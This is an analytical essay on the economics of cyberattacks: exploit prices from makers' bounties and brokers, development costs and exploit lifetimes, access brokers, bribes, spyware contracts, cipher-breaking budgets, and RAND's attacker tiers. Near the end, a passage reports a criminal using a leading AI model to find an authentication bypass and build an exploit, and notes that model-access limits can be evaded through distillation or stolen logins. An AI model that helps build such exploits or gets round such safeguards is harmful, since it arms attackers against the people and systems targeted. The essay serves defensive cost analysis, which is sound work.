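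These accounts give only the researchers' side, and one of them blamed disorganisation at Apple, not bad faith. Duplicates are also less surprising than Mysk thought, because companies search their own products and Ozment's dissertation found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently discover the same flaws. An earlier version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* warned that flaws less than seven days old were very unlikely to earn a reward if researchers had found them by fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it fails). Google's own fuzzers had often found them already. Researchers who expect such refusals will search less, whoever is right about Mysk's report, and an unclaimed reward then supports only a lower estimate of the attacker's cost.

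Researchers can't claim a reward if the programme isn't accepting their reports. Apple had capped the number of open reports by August 2026, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). Google had paused its bounty for open-source software by October, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

The hardest condition to meet is that whoever finds the flaw would sell it to the maker. In October 2025 Apple said that it had paid several rewards of $500,000 and mentioned none higher, although its top reward was then $1 million. Even if nobody had ever claimed the $1 million, that would not show that a zero-click iPhone chain cost more than that to develop. Apple does say that the spyware chains it sees cost millions, though a phone maker has an interest in saying so. But the people who built those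 chains did not bring them to Apple, because they could make more money by using them or selling them elsewhere, and they would have had the same reason if a chain had cost them $200,000.

### Why makers and brokers pay different prices

The table compares the makers' current top rewards with the nearest broker offers. The makers' figures come from Apple and from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. The brokers did not always state whether a phone exploit chain had to work without a click.

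| Attack | Maker's top reward | Broker's advertised maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million | Crowdfense, 2024: $5–7 million; Operation Zero, 2025: $2.5 million |
| Zero-click Android chain with persistence | $1.5 million (Google's Pixel phones only) | Crowdfense, 2024: $5 million; Operation Zero, 2025: $2.5 million |
| Data from a locked phone in the attacker's hands | $500,000 (Apple) | Zerodium, until January 2019: $15,000 for a passcode bypass |

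Crowdfense offers about three times what phone makers pay for phone exploit chains, while Operation Zero's offers are closer to the makers' rewards. The gap was wider before Apple doubled its top reward in November 2025. Apple's bonuses could bring the total to $5 million for a chain that defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, and uses flaws found only in a test version of the software. According to SecurityWeek, Apple told reporters that such a payment was possible but unlikely. Apple pays more for flaws in test versions because it can fix them before release. A broker would probably pay little extra for them, since few of its customers' targets run test versions.

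For locked phones, the order is reversed. Apple now offers over thirty times what Zerodium did, although the offers are years apart and the products may differ. Most of a broker's customers don't have the phone in hand, while Apple wants to fix the flaw on every iPhone that might be lost or stolen. A maker's reward can therefore be far above or far below what attackers pay.

Most bounty payments are smaller than brokers' offers, partly because the seller does less work. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* explains why many finders report a flaw without writing a reliable exploit for it. For example, someone who earns $300,000 a year from finding flaws gives up $25,000 to $50,000 by spending a month or two on an exploit, so the exploit has to add at least that much to the price to be worth writing. The article recommends that makers take advantage of this by paying for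 flaws that an attacker would need, mostly ignoring whether other defences would have stopped the attack.

Apple pays up to $10,000 for an attack through its Safari browser that runs code only inside the process displaying the web page. The maximum rises to $300,000 if the attack also escapes the sandbox, and to $1 million if it reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system. An analyst who took the first figure as the price of "a Safari exploit" would underestimate the price of taking over the phone by a factor of 100.

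Makers' and brokers' requirements are more alike for the highest payouts. Apple requires a full working exploit chain that runs on its latest hardware and software. Google's earlier Android rules also considered how reliably an exploit worked and whether the user might notice it. But a maker only needs proof that the attack works, whereas a broker's customers need a tool they can keep using, perhaps on several phone models and after software updates.

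The two kinds of buyer also have opposite uses for the flaw, since a maker fixes it and a broker's customers pay for the time it stays unfixed. The value of that time to a spy agency has little to do with how much Apple gains from the fix.

Bounty hunters and people who sell to brokers also bear different risks. If somebody else reports the flaw to the maker first, a bounty hunter gets nothing, while someone who has sold it to a broker loses only the remaining instalments. But a bounty hunter who has already been paid loses nothing when the maker issues a patch. Apple usually decides on a reward only after fixing the flaw. Since 2025 it has paid sooner when researchers capture a "target flag", a marker built into its software that proves how far an attack got, an idea it borrowed from hacking competitions.

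Some researchers would choose the maker even if it paid much less. Selling to a broker can be illegal, as it now generally is for Americans dealing with Operation Zero, and the seller may not want to help a government spy on people. Apple also names researchers in its public security notices, whereas a broker needs the flaw kept secret. Ozment noted in 2004 that analysts were reporting flaws for no money, apparently for the reputation. Many people who would sell an exploit to Apple for $500,000 would therefore not sell it to a criminal for the same sum, so a claimed bounty is weaker evidence of what an attacker could buy than Schechter assumed. The bounty still suggests that an attacker with the same skills could have built the exploit for less than the bounty.

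### What finders usually receive

Top rewards are rare, so the makers' published totals give a better idea of what people actually receive.

| Programme | Period | Total paid | Researchers paid | Mean per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome only | 2024 | $3.4 million | 137 | $24,800 |
| Google, all programmes | 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | $17,900 |
| Google, all programmes | 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | $22,900 |
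| Apple | 2020 to October 2025 | Over $35 million | Over 800 | About $44,000 |

Heise's *Google* gives the totals for all of Google's programmes. Apple's mean covers more than five years, so it comes to less than $9,000 a year for each researcher. These means are also per person, and many people sent in more than one report. For Chrome in 2024, the mean was about $10,000 per valid report, and the highest reward was $100,115.

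The median payment must be even lower than the mean, because a few large rewards raise the mean. For example, nine rewards of $2,500 and one of $250,000 have a mean of $27,250 and a median of $2,500. Rewards of both sizes are realistic for Chrome. Google paid over $3.7 million for Chrome flaws in 2025, and two $250,000 rewards would make up more than an eighth of that. The September 2026 update includes a $500 reward for a flaw that Google rated as high severity.

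Google cut its ordinary Chrome rewards in May 2026 and raised them again that October. The basic reward for a memory flaw is now $2,000, and a flaw that lets an attacker write chosen data into memory can earn up to $20,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Android Authority reported that the May cuts left the maximum reward for a full chain of Chrome exploits at $250,000.

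It is harder to tell how finders respond to higher rewards. Between 2024 and 2025, Google's total payments rose by 45%, while the number of researchers it paid rose by only 13%. The same people may have worked harder or found more valuable flaws, or Google may have paid more for similar work. Google also launched new programmes and changed its rules that year, so the totals don't show which explanation is right.

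Companies can also get more reports by rewarding people who build tools for finding flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market in which defenders use up attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently by rewarding such tools and techniques. HackerOne has a stake in the subject because it runs bounties for other companies, but Google has adopted a version of the idea. In October 2026, Google brought back a $2,000 bonus for researchers who build new fuzzers for Chrome, Gangwar reported. Once built, a good fuzzer can find many flaws for little more than the cost of running it, so the first flaw it finds may cost far more than the fiftieth, even if Google pays the same reward for both.

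## The full cost of compromising a target

An intelligence service that buys the photo exploit to read a trade negotiator's messages still has to do most of the work, none of which is included in the exploit's price. It has to find out her phone number and her phone's model and software version. It needs servers that nobody can trace back to it, and a sender she won't find suspicious. Once the exploit has worked, another program has to stay on the phone, copy her messages and send them out without her noticing. Then somebody has to translate and read them.

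Even the cost of producing the exploit itself is easy to underestimate. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of more than 200 exploits from a group of developers they call BUSBY, covering 2002 to 2016. The median time to build a working exploit was 22 days after a flaw was found. Other developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw took about a month on average. At a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads, labour costs about $30,000 per exploit.

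That figure leaves out failed searches. If only one in three month-long searches turned up a usable flaw, the figure would rise to about $64,000. It also leaves out test equipment and the updates that keep an exploit working on new versions, and it uses the median build time, although one exploit took 955 days to build. An exploit chain for a current phone, for which brokers offer millions, presumably costs far more.

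Ablon and Bogart use "implant" to mean a program that maintains and uses the access an exploit has opened. An implant can cost more than the exploit. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, modelled what the Marines would have to spend on such tools. Drawing on the programme office's experience, they assumed that an implant takes at least four times the resources of an exploit, and that a payload, the part that achieves the weapon's purpose, takes three-quarters of the resources of an exploit. If an operation needed one of each, the exploit would make up 17% of the development cost. An implant can work with many exploits, so an organisation that buys in bulk needs fewer implants than exploits, and exploits make up a larger share of its costs. The model's portfolio has 75 exploits for every 15 implants and 10 payloads,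 so exploits account for about 53% of the purchase cost.

These ratios are more useful than the model's dollar figures. Tierney and colleagues set the costs of simple, medium and complex exploits at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up Zerodium's price range, which runs from $10,000 to $2.5 million. That puts a simple exploit at $632,500, nearly eight times what Hacking Team paid for its Adobe Reader exploit.

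Many attackers don't need a zero-day at all. Ablon and Bogart thought that many operations, and perhaps most, used flaws that were already public.

### Comparing routes

To compare ways of attacking a target, we can separate what the attacker pays once from what each attempt costs:

expected cost per target = fixed cost / number of targets sharing it + cost per attempt / chance of success

The second part accounts for failed attempts, since an attempt that works one time in five takes five tries on average. The cost to compromise is the lowest result among the routes open to the attacker.

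In this invented example, an attacker can buy an exploit chain, buy stolen access to the target's network or bribe an employee.

| Route | Fixed cost | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost with 1 target | Cost per target with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit chain | $3 million | $50,000 | 50% | $3.1 million | $250,000 |
| Stolen access | None | $43,000 | 10% | $430,000 | $430,000 |
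| Bribe | None | $100,000 | 20% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The cost of compromising the same company depends on who is attacking it. For an attacker with only one target, stolen access is the better choice because it costs $430,000, about a seventh as much as the chain. The chain becomes the better choice at ten targets. With 20 targets, it is the cheapest option at $250,000 per target, made up of $150,000 for the chain and $100,000 for an average of two attempts. A service that already owns the chain and would not otherwise use it up pays only $100,000 for one more target.

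A defence raises the cost to compromise only if it affects the cheapest route, and only until another route becomes cheaper. If the company's software supplier doubled the cost of the chain to $6 million, the cost for the attacker with one target wouldn't change. For the attacker with 20 targets, the cost would rise from $250,000 to $400,000, and could rise by at most another $30,000 before stolen access became cheaper. If the company instead halved the chance that stolen access works, that route would cost $860,000, but the attacker with one target would switch to bribery and pay $500,000.

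The formula assumes that the attacker can keep trying, and that each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts. The result is an average, so the actual cost can be higher. An attacker who makes ten attempts with stolen access spends $430,000 and still has a 35% chance of failing every time.

Independence between attempts is the assumption most likely to fail. The 10% chance for stolen access could mean that every company's defences miss one intrusion in ten, or that one company in ten has defences that miss every intrusion and the rest catch them all. A thief who will rob any company pays $430,000 per success on average either way. In the second case, a spy who needs one particular company would either get in on the first try, for $43,000, or never get in. He would do better to try stolen access once and switch to another route if it failed,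 but the formula doesn't allow for switching.

### What the substitutes cost

Access brokers break into company networks and sell access to other criminals, often as a login to a remote-access service. The security company Rapid7 collected 530 sales threads from five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. Its report, *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), gives an average asking price of $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

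Access to a typical company has probably not become forty times as expensive. Much of the increase comes from DarkForums, a forum with very high asking prices that was not in the previous year's sample. On RAMP, which had almost as many offers, the average was about $6,400. Among the three older forums, the average rose sixfold at Exploit and halved at BreachForums, while XSS had too few offers to analyse.

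Other figures are far lower. In an earlier Rapid7 report, nearly 40% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000. According to the security training organisation SANS, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the average for 2025 at about $671 and found that prices were falling. Nobody knows how many of the most expensive offers found a buyer, so a few thousand dollars is a better estimate than $113,275 for ordinary access. Access to a large enterprise may cost much more.

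The invented example allows $43,000 per attempt. If the login costs $3,000, the other $40,000 pays people to explore the network, get control of more machines, find the data and copy it without setting off an alarm. Buyers can skip part of this work if the access comes with administrator rights over the victim's Windows network, as it did in 32% of the offers in Rapid7's sample that stated a level of privilege. Another 43% came with an ordinary user's rights.

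Brokers can sell only the access they have. An extortionist who will accept any large retailer as a target can browse the listings, but a spy who wants access to one specific ministry may find none for sale.

Bribe prices are harder to find because they usually become public only when the police get involved. In 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov. In 2025 Brazilian police arrested an employee of C&M Software, which connects banks to the country's instant payment system. He had reportedly sold his login and other help to thieves for about 15,000 reais (less than $3,000), and they used it to steal roughly $100 million.

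The bribe that Tesla's employee turned down was over 300 times the size of the one in Brazil, so the size of a bribe seems to depend heavily on the person. We can't tell from these cases how often bribes succeed, because a successful one may never be discovered. They do show why an attacker can't simply repeat a failed attempt. An employee who refuses may warn the employer, making the next bribe less likely to work, and whoever offers the bribe risks prison. A formula in dollars leaves out that risk unless the analyst puts a price on it, as Schechter and Smith did for their thief.

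Governments can also buy commercial spyware. An NSO executive testified in WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company that from 2018 to 2020 NSO charged European governments a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million to $2 million, according to TechCentral's report on the testimony. The standard price works out at about $467,000 per device, but the limit applies only to phones watched at the same time. A customer who used each of the 15 slots to watch four phones in turn would pay about $117,000 per phone.

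Leaked prices for other products are of similar size. CyberInsider's *Global spyware industry thriving despite sanctions and exposure* lists €8 million for monitoring 100 devices with Predator, or €80,000 each, and €6 million per deployment of a Candiru product. Governments' total payments vary much more. Colombia's president said that the country's police intelligence service had made two payments of $5.5 million each to NSO, according to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*. According to *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (2025), Saudi Arabia reportedly paid NSO $55 million, Mexico paid $61 million over several years, and the price depends partly on the number of simultaneous targets and on extras such as zero-click attacks.

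Two attackers with the same budget can face very different costs to compromise the same phone. NSO's customers share the cost of its exploits, and the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to its head of research. A small state with $7 million can therefore do things it couldn't if it had to build everything itself. A criminal gang with the same budget doesn't have this option, because NSO sells only to governments.

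### How long an exploit lasts

The number of targets that share an exploit's fixed cost depends on how long the exploit works. Suppose an attacker goes after r targets a year with an exploit that would last L years on average if he never gave it away, and each target brings a chance d that he exposes it. If these rates stay constant, he can expect to use it on this many targets:

number of targets = 1 / (1 / (r × L) + d)

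With ten targets a year, a two-year life and no risk of exposure, the exploit serves 20 targets, as in the example. If each target brings a 5% risk of exposure, it serves ten, and the chain costs $400,000 per target instead of $250,000. Spending money to stay hidden raises the cost per attempt but lowers d, so the exploit serves more targets.

Ablon and Bogart's data remain the best-known evidence on L. For 127 of BUSBY's exploits, they knew when the developers had found the flaw and whether it had since become public. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years from discovery and a median of about five. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The few exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so buyers may get less use out of their exploits than builders do.

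The study also calculated how much of a stockpile becomes public in a year, with a median of 5.76%. That is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5% of exploits die each year if they die at a constant rate. The two calculations cover different sets of exploits, since the yearly one includes some whose status was unknown. The 5.76% is also a median across years that varied a great deal. The lifetime estimate is better for the formula because it accounts for exploits that were still alive when the study ended.

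Both figures measure how often a flaw becomes public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry more about a rival state secretly finding the same flaw. Publication matters more for estimating an attacker's costs, because it usually leads to a patch. But a second finder who keeps the flaw secret also matters, since a careless one can get it discovered.

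Bug reports give another measure of how often people find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%. A first version of the study put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated on its own.

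An attacker can't treat 12.7% as the yearly risk of losing an exploit. Most second reports in Chrome came soon after the first, and only 10 of 195 came more than six months later, presumably because the maker had fixed the flaw by then. An attacker's secret flaw can stay open to discovery for years, which would make 12.7% too low an estimate of the risk over an exploit's whole life. But it may also be too high, because bug hunters often search the same products with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers look for different flaws with different methods.

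People also tend to find flaws in clusters. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other. According to Ablon and Bogart, the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used a flaw in how computers handle fonts, and once researchers learned this, so many people searched for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole category. An attacker with five exploits of the same kind can lose them all at once, so they are a weaker reserve than they seem.

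Later data from Tierney and colleagues suggest that vulnerabilities stay usable for much less time. They examined 233 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2022, most of which attackers had used before a patch existed. On average, a vulnerability stayed usable for 132 days in phones, 126 in desktop software and 165 in desktop operating systems. The average was 1,115 days for company network equipment and servers, and 1,078 for home routers and similar devices, but these two groups together contained only 18 vulnerabilities.

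The gap between 6.9 years and 132 days overstates any fall in exploit lifetimes. Tierney and colleagues seldom knew when a flaw had entered the software, so they counted from the last major release before its discovery. This makes a flaw that had survived several releases look younger than it was. Their sample also contains only flaws that somebody found, while Ablon and Bogart's includes many that were still secret. Both differences lower the later figures. Faster updates may also have shortened lifetimes, but we can't tell by how much from these two studies.

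The cost per target depends heavily on which figure is used for the exploit's lifetime. With ten targets a year and no risk of exposure, a $3 million chain that lasts 6.9 years costs about $143,000 per target, including the cost of the attempts. If it lasts 132 days, it reaches fewer than four targets at about $930,000 each, and stolen access becomes the cheapest route. AI tools that find flaws faster could lower the cost by making new exploits cheaper, but could also raise it by shortening the life of existing ones.

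Tierney and colleagues' model shows the same effect on a whole programme. To keep at least five tools working at all times, the Marines would need to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years, depending mostly on how complex the tools are. If every minor software update disabled the tools that worked against the previous version, they would have to buy twice as many, and the most complex tools would then cost about $625 million in total. The dollar amounts are based on Zerodium's price list and share its weaknesses, but the doubling results from the tools' shorter lifetimes.

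### Scoring effort without money

Security evaluators have long had a way to describe an attack's difficulty without putting a price on it. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, uses a score called attack potential. An evaluator rates what an attack requires on five factors and adds up the points. These are the ranges in version 3.1 of the evaluation method:

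| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Closely guarded design secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult to get: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

An attack that takes one expert two months with public information, easily available equipment and unlimited access scores 7 for time and 6 for expertise, or 13 in total. If it also requires sensitive design documents, it scores another 7, which brings the total to 20. A total of 20 to 24 means the attack requires "high" attack potential, and a higher total is rated beyond high.

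Unlike a budget, the score reflects an insider's advantages. Someone who already has the design documents and access to the product can skip up to 21 points that an outsider would need. The score also separates time from staff. At Ablon and Bogart's rates, $210,000 pays for one expert for a year or twelve experts for a month, but twelve experts can't always finish in a month what one could do in a year.

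But attacks with the same score can cost very different amounts, so a company can't compare a score with its security budget. Four months of work by a proficient person with specialised equipment scores 20, and so does a day's work by an expert who has sensitive documents and a custom-built tool. The labour in the first case would cost up to $70,000 at the same rates. The cost of the second depends almost entirely on what the documents and the tool cost, which the method doesn't record.

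For smart cards, evaluators score the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. The two scores resemble a fixed cost and a cost per attempt, but evaluators add them together, so the number of targets doesn't affect the total. An attack that is hard to develop and easy to repeat can therefore get a reassuring score even if a thief could use it on a million cards. The score also covers only the product, not the organisation that uses it. Certifications commonly assume that administrators are trustworthy, so the risk that someone bribes them doesn't affect the score.

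## What a given budget lets an attacker do

Cryptographers were calculating what an attacker could do with a given budget almost twenty years before Zerodium published its first price list. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) described five attackers, from a lone hacker to an intelligence agency, and calculated how quickly each could break an encrypted message.

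### The price of breaking a cipher

An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. Keys of 40 bits, the longest that US export rules generally allowed at the time, have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher, have about 65,000 times as many.

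| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
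| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The times follow from a short formula:

average time = (number of keys / 2) / (number of chips × keys per second per chip)

For example, a programmable chip cost $400 installed and could test 30 million DES keys a second. A small business with $10,000 could buy 25 of them and test 750 million keys a second, which gives the 556 days in the table.

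Budget was a good measure of what an attacker could do here because the attack was a known computation and the chips had public prices. An attacker could divide the search among any number of chips, so doubling the budget halved the time. Vulnerability research is less predictable, since twice as many researchers may find twice as many flaws or only the same ones.

Even for ciphers, speed did not rise in proportion to budget. The corporate department had 30 times the small business's budget but could find a DES key about 4,000 times faster, because it could afford custom chips. These tested over 100 times as many keys per dollar, but an attacker had to pay engineers to design them and then order them in bulk. At the other extreme, two French students had recently broken a 40-bit key in a few days at no cost, using idle computers at their school.

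In 1998 the EFF, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, tested such estimates by building a machine to break DES. US officials had claimed that breaking DES would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. The EFF spent less than $250,000 and less than a year on its machine, which found the key to a test message in 56 hours.

The EFF had been somewhat lucky, because its machine found the key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities. At 88 billion keys a second, an average search would have taken nearly five days. By Blaze and colleagues' figures, $250,000 worth of custom chips should have needed only about four hours. The gap is probably because they assumed a constant price per chip, while most of the EFF's money went on one-time research and design, according to the chip company Rambus. A second machine would have cost much less. For an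 attacker starting from nothing, the estimate was therefore too low by a factor of almost 30, even though the computation was known and the prices were public. It was still right that a small organisation could afford to break DES.

Blaze and colleagues also warned that their figures assumed the cipher had no shortcuts, which cryptographers consider a rash assumption. Their table therefore shows the most an attacker would have to spend on hardware if the cipher has no shortcuts, and an attacker who finds one might spend far less.

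### What RAND's budgets could buy

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* does something similar for stealing an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which is a much less predictable attack. For each of five tiers of attacker, experts estimated the chance that a single operation could carry out various kinds of attack against an average technology company with basic security. The table compares two of these estimates with prices from earlier sections.

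| Budget | Staff and time | Something the budget could buy | Chance of finding and using a zero-day | Chance of access to zero-days at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One person, several days | Most hacking tools on criminal forums | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| $10,000 | One person, several weeks | A login to an ordinary company's network | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| $1 million | Ten people, several months | The FBI's $900,000 passcode bypass | 60–80% | 20–40% |
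| $10 million | 100 people, a year | One zero-click phone chain | Over 80% | 60–80% |
| $1 billion | 1,000 people, years | Any exploit on a broker's list | Over 80% | Over 80% |

An attacker with $1,000 can't buy a zero-day, since RAND puts the price at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. But RAND estimates that he has a 40–60% chance of getting in through a flaw that already has a patch, and the same chance of tricking an employee. One service that sends deceptive emails and can get past two-step logins costs $400 a month.

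With $10,000, the attacker can afford only the cheapest zero-days. He could also look for one himself, but he has only several weeks, and Ablon and Bogart's figures suggest that finding a flaw and building an exploit takes about seven. RAND's 20–40% estimate seems reasonable for that.

A million dollars would pay for several exploits for ordinary desktop software at the prices Hacking Team paid, or for the bribe that the Tesla employee turned down. It would not pay for a current zero-click exploit chain for a phone. In the previous section's invented example, an attacker with this budget would have to use stolen access or a bribe, and could afford either.

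With $10 million, the attacker could buy one of the phone chains for which Crowdfense offers $5 million to $9 million, if a broker would sell it without much markup. But an attacker starting from nothing must also buy the other tools. If the exploit takes 17% of the budget, as in Tierney and colleagues' model, he could spend about $1.7 million on it, less than any of the brokers' recent top offers for a phone chain. RAND's attacker at this level already has "vast infrastructure", so he can spend most of the money on the chain.

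A billion dollars would buy more than 140 exploit chains at $7 million each, but there is no sign that anyone has 140 to sell. Crowdfense's announced budget for buying exploits was $30 million. An attacker this rich would soon run out of chains to buy and would have to hire people to make them, which takes years.

It is not clear whether RAND's budgets include salaries. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of $210,000 per person per year, 100 people would cost $21 million a year, over twice their tier's $10 million budget. That budget would pay for about 48 people for a year and leave nothing for exploits. Four weeks of one person's time would cost about $16,000, also more than the $10,000 allowed. Either these attackers pay much lower salaries, or somebody else already pays the staff and the budget covers only the extra spending.

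RAND's percentages are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only some of the attacks. They agreed much more about the three weaker tiers than about the two strongest. They disagreed most about a few attacks, including access to zero-days at scale. This is a problem for anyone setting a budget, because RAND considers an attacker with 50 zero-days a different kind of threat from one with two. Layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two may not stop one with 50, who can use a new exploit on every layer.

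### Where money doesn't help

Some sellers restrict who can buy from them. NSO, for example, sells only to governments. Even approved buyers can't rely on the market. DeSombre Bernsen describes "feast-or-famine" contract cycles and warns that a government that has bought one capability may not find a similar one later. Middlemen with government connections raise prices and erode trust between buyers and sellers. A new buyer, however rich, would have to find sellers, persuade them to sell and judge the quality of what they offered.

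Skills also take time to acquire. An attacker in RAND's top tier has staff whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and it has built up access to networks over decades. If a government with no experience of hacking budgeted $1 billion for it, that government would probably be much weaker than a top-tier attacker in its first years.

Protection from prosecution is even harder to buy. RAND lists "legal cover" among the resources of its two strongest tiers. In 2025 American prosecutors charged ten people, two of them Chinese police officers, over hacking by i-Soon, a company they allege worked for China's police and intelligence services. All ten were still at large when the charges became public, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. Kriuchkov, who tried to bribe the Tesla employee,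 had no such protection, and the FBI arrested him.

Under Schechter and Smith's formula, an exploit is worth more to a thief who doesn't risk punishment. The thief in the earlier example expected to earn $4,000 from each theft, less $1,000 for the risk of punishment, and the exploit was worth $300,000 to him. If he lived somewhere the police would leave him alone, it would be worth $400,000. He might then pay for an attack that an equally rich thief who risked punishment would not.

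Access to the strongest AI models has recently become another such advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were given it to secure their software, and others could not get it by offering to pay more. In June the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

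Such limits may delay attackers more than they stop them. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes industrial-scale efforts in China to copy the abilities of leading models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It also reports that a criminal used a leading AI model to find a way past two-factor authentication, build an exploit and use it before any defender knew of the flaw. An attacker could also steal an approved user's login. Anyone setting a budget for this kind of attacker should therefore specify which models the attacker can use and whether their safeguards work, since two teams with $1 million each may otherwise have very different abilities.

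### Capability below the market price

Some attackers get capability for much less than the market price. Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide software or hardware there to report vulnerabilities in their products within two days to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the two-day deadline.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares the reports with the police and with China's national centre for computer emergencies. The centre's partners can also see them, including an office of the Ministry of State Security (a Chinese intelligence agency) and a company that has worked for the army and has links to a large hack in the United States.

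The law requires the product, its version and the flaw's technical characteristics, according to the translation in *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022). It doesn't require an exploit, so the state still has to build one. But finding the flaw usually costs more than building the exploit. In the previous section's estimate, which assumed that one search in three succeeds, the searches made up about four-fifths of the labour cost.

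The product's maker also knows about the flaw, however, and will probably fix it. If the state needed 22 days to build an exploit, the median Ablon and Bogart report, a patch would often arrive before the exploit was ready. Flaws from this source are therefore worth less than the secret, exclusive ones that brokers want.

The Ministry of State Security has another source, which may be more valuable. Cary and Del Rosso found 151 security companies that must supply vulnerabilities to the ministry's own database. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, of which at least 141 are critical. If a third of the critical ones led to working exploits, the ministry would get almost 50 a year, the number RAND uses to illustrate access at scale. Fifty exploits would cost about $4 million at the $80,500 that Hacking Team paid for its Adobe Reader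 exploit, or hundreds of millions at the prices of phone exploit chains.

The number of these flaws that China's hackers use is uncertain. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry almost certainly evaluates the flaws for use in attacks. They also cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the 2021 law and thought the law was the likely cause. But they note that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

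The law may also make exploits more expensive for everyone else, because it forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who sold a flaw to a foreign broker would therefore break it. Even reporting to the maker can cause trouble. In 2021 a researcher at the technology company Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its maintainers. The ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Yet Scott and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected on the number of flaws that Chinese researchers reported to makers. They had no data on sales to brokers.

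Chinese agencies can also hire hackers cheaply. In February 2024 someone leaked more than 570 files from i-Soon, including contracts and chat messages, according to the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. The files show that i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An online dump of Chinese hacking documents offers a rare window* (2024). That is about two-thirds of what Hacking Team paid for its Adobe Reader exploit. A local government in China paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, the Star Tribune reported. The American indictment alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox, and charged extra to analyse the contents.

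Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, thinks the $55,000 reflects a large supply of contractors, according to Dark Reading. Chat messages quoted in *A Chinese Snowden?* (2024) support this. Two contractors complained in 2022 that clients were offering only 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month (about $10,000 to $11,000), too little to make a profit. The economy ministry's price, 400,000 yuan, would pay for five months at the higher rate.

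i-Soon's prices show what its customers had to pay, which helps a defender estimate those customers' budgets. The prices may not show what the attacks cost to carry out, because i-Soon may sometimes have worked at a loss. It could also spread its costs across customers, who included at least 43 police and intelligence offices. It sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to several of them.

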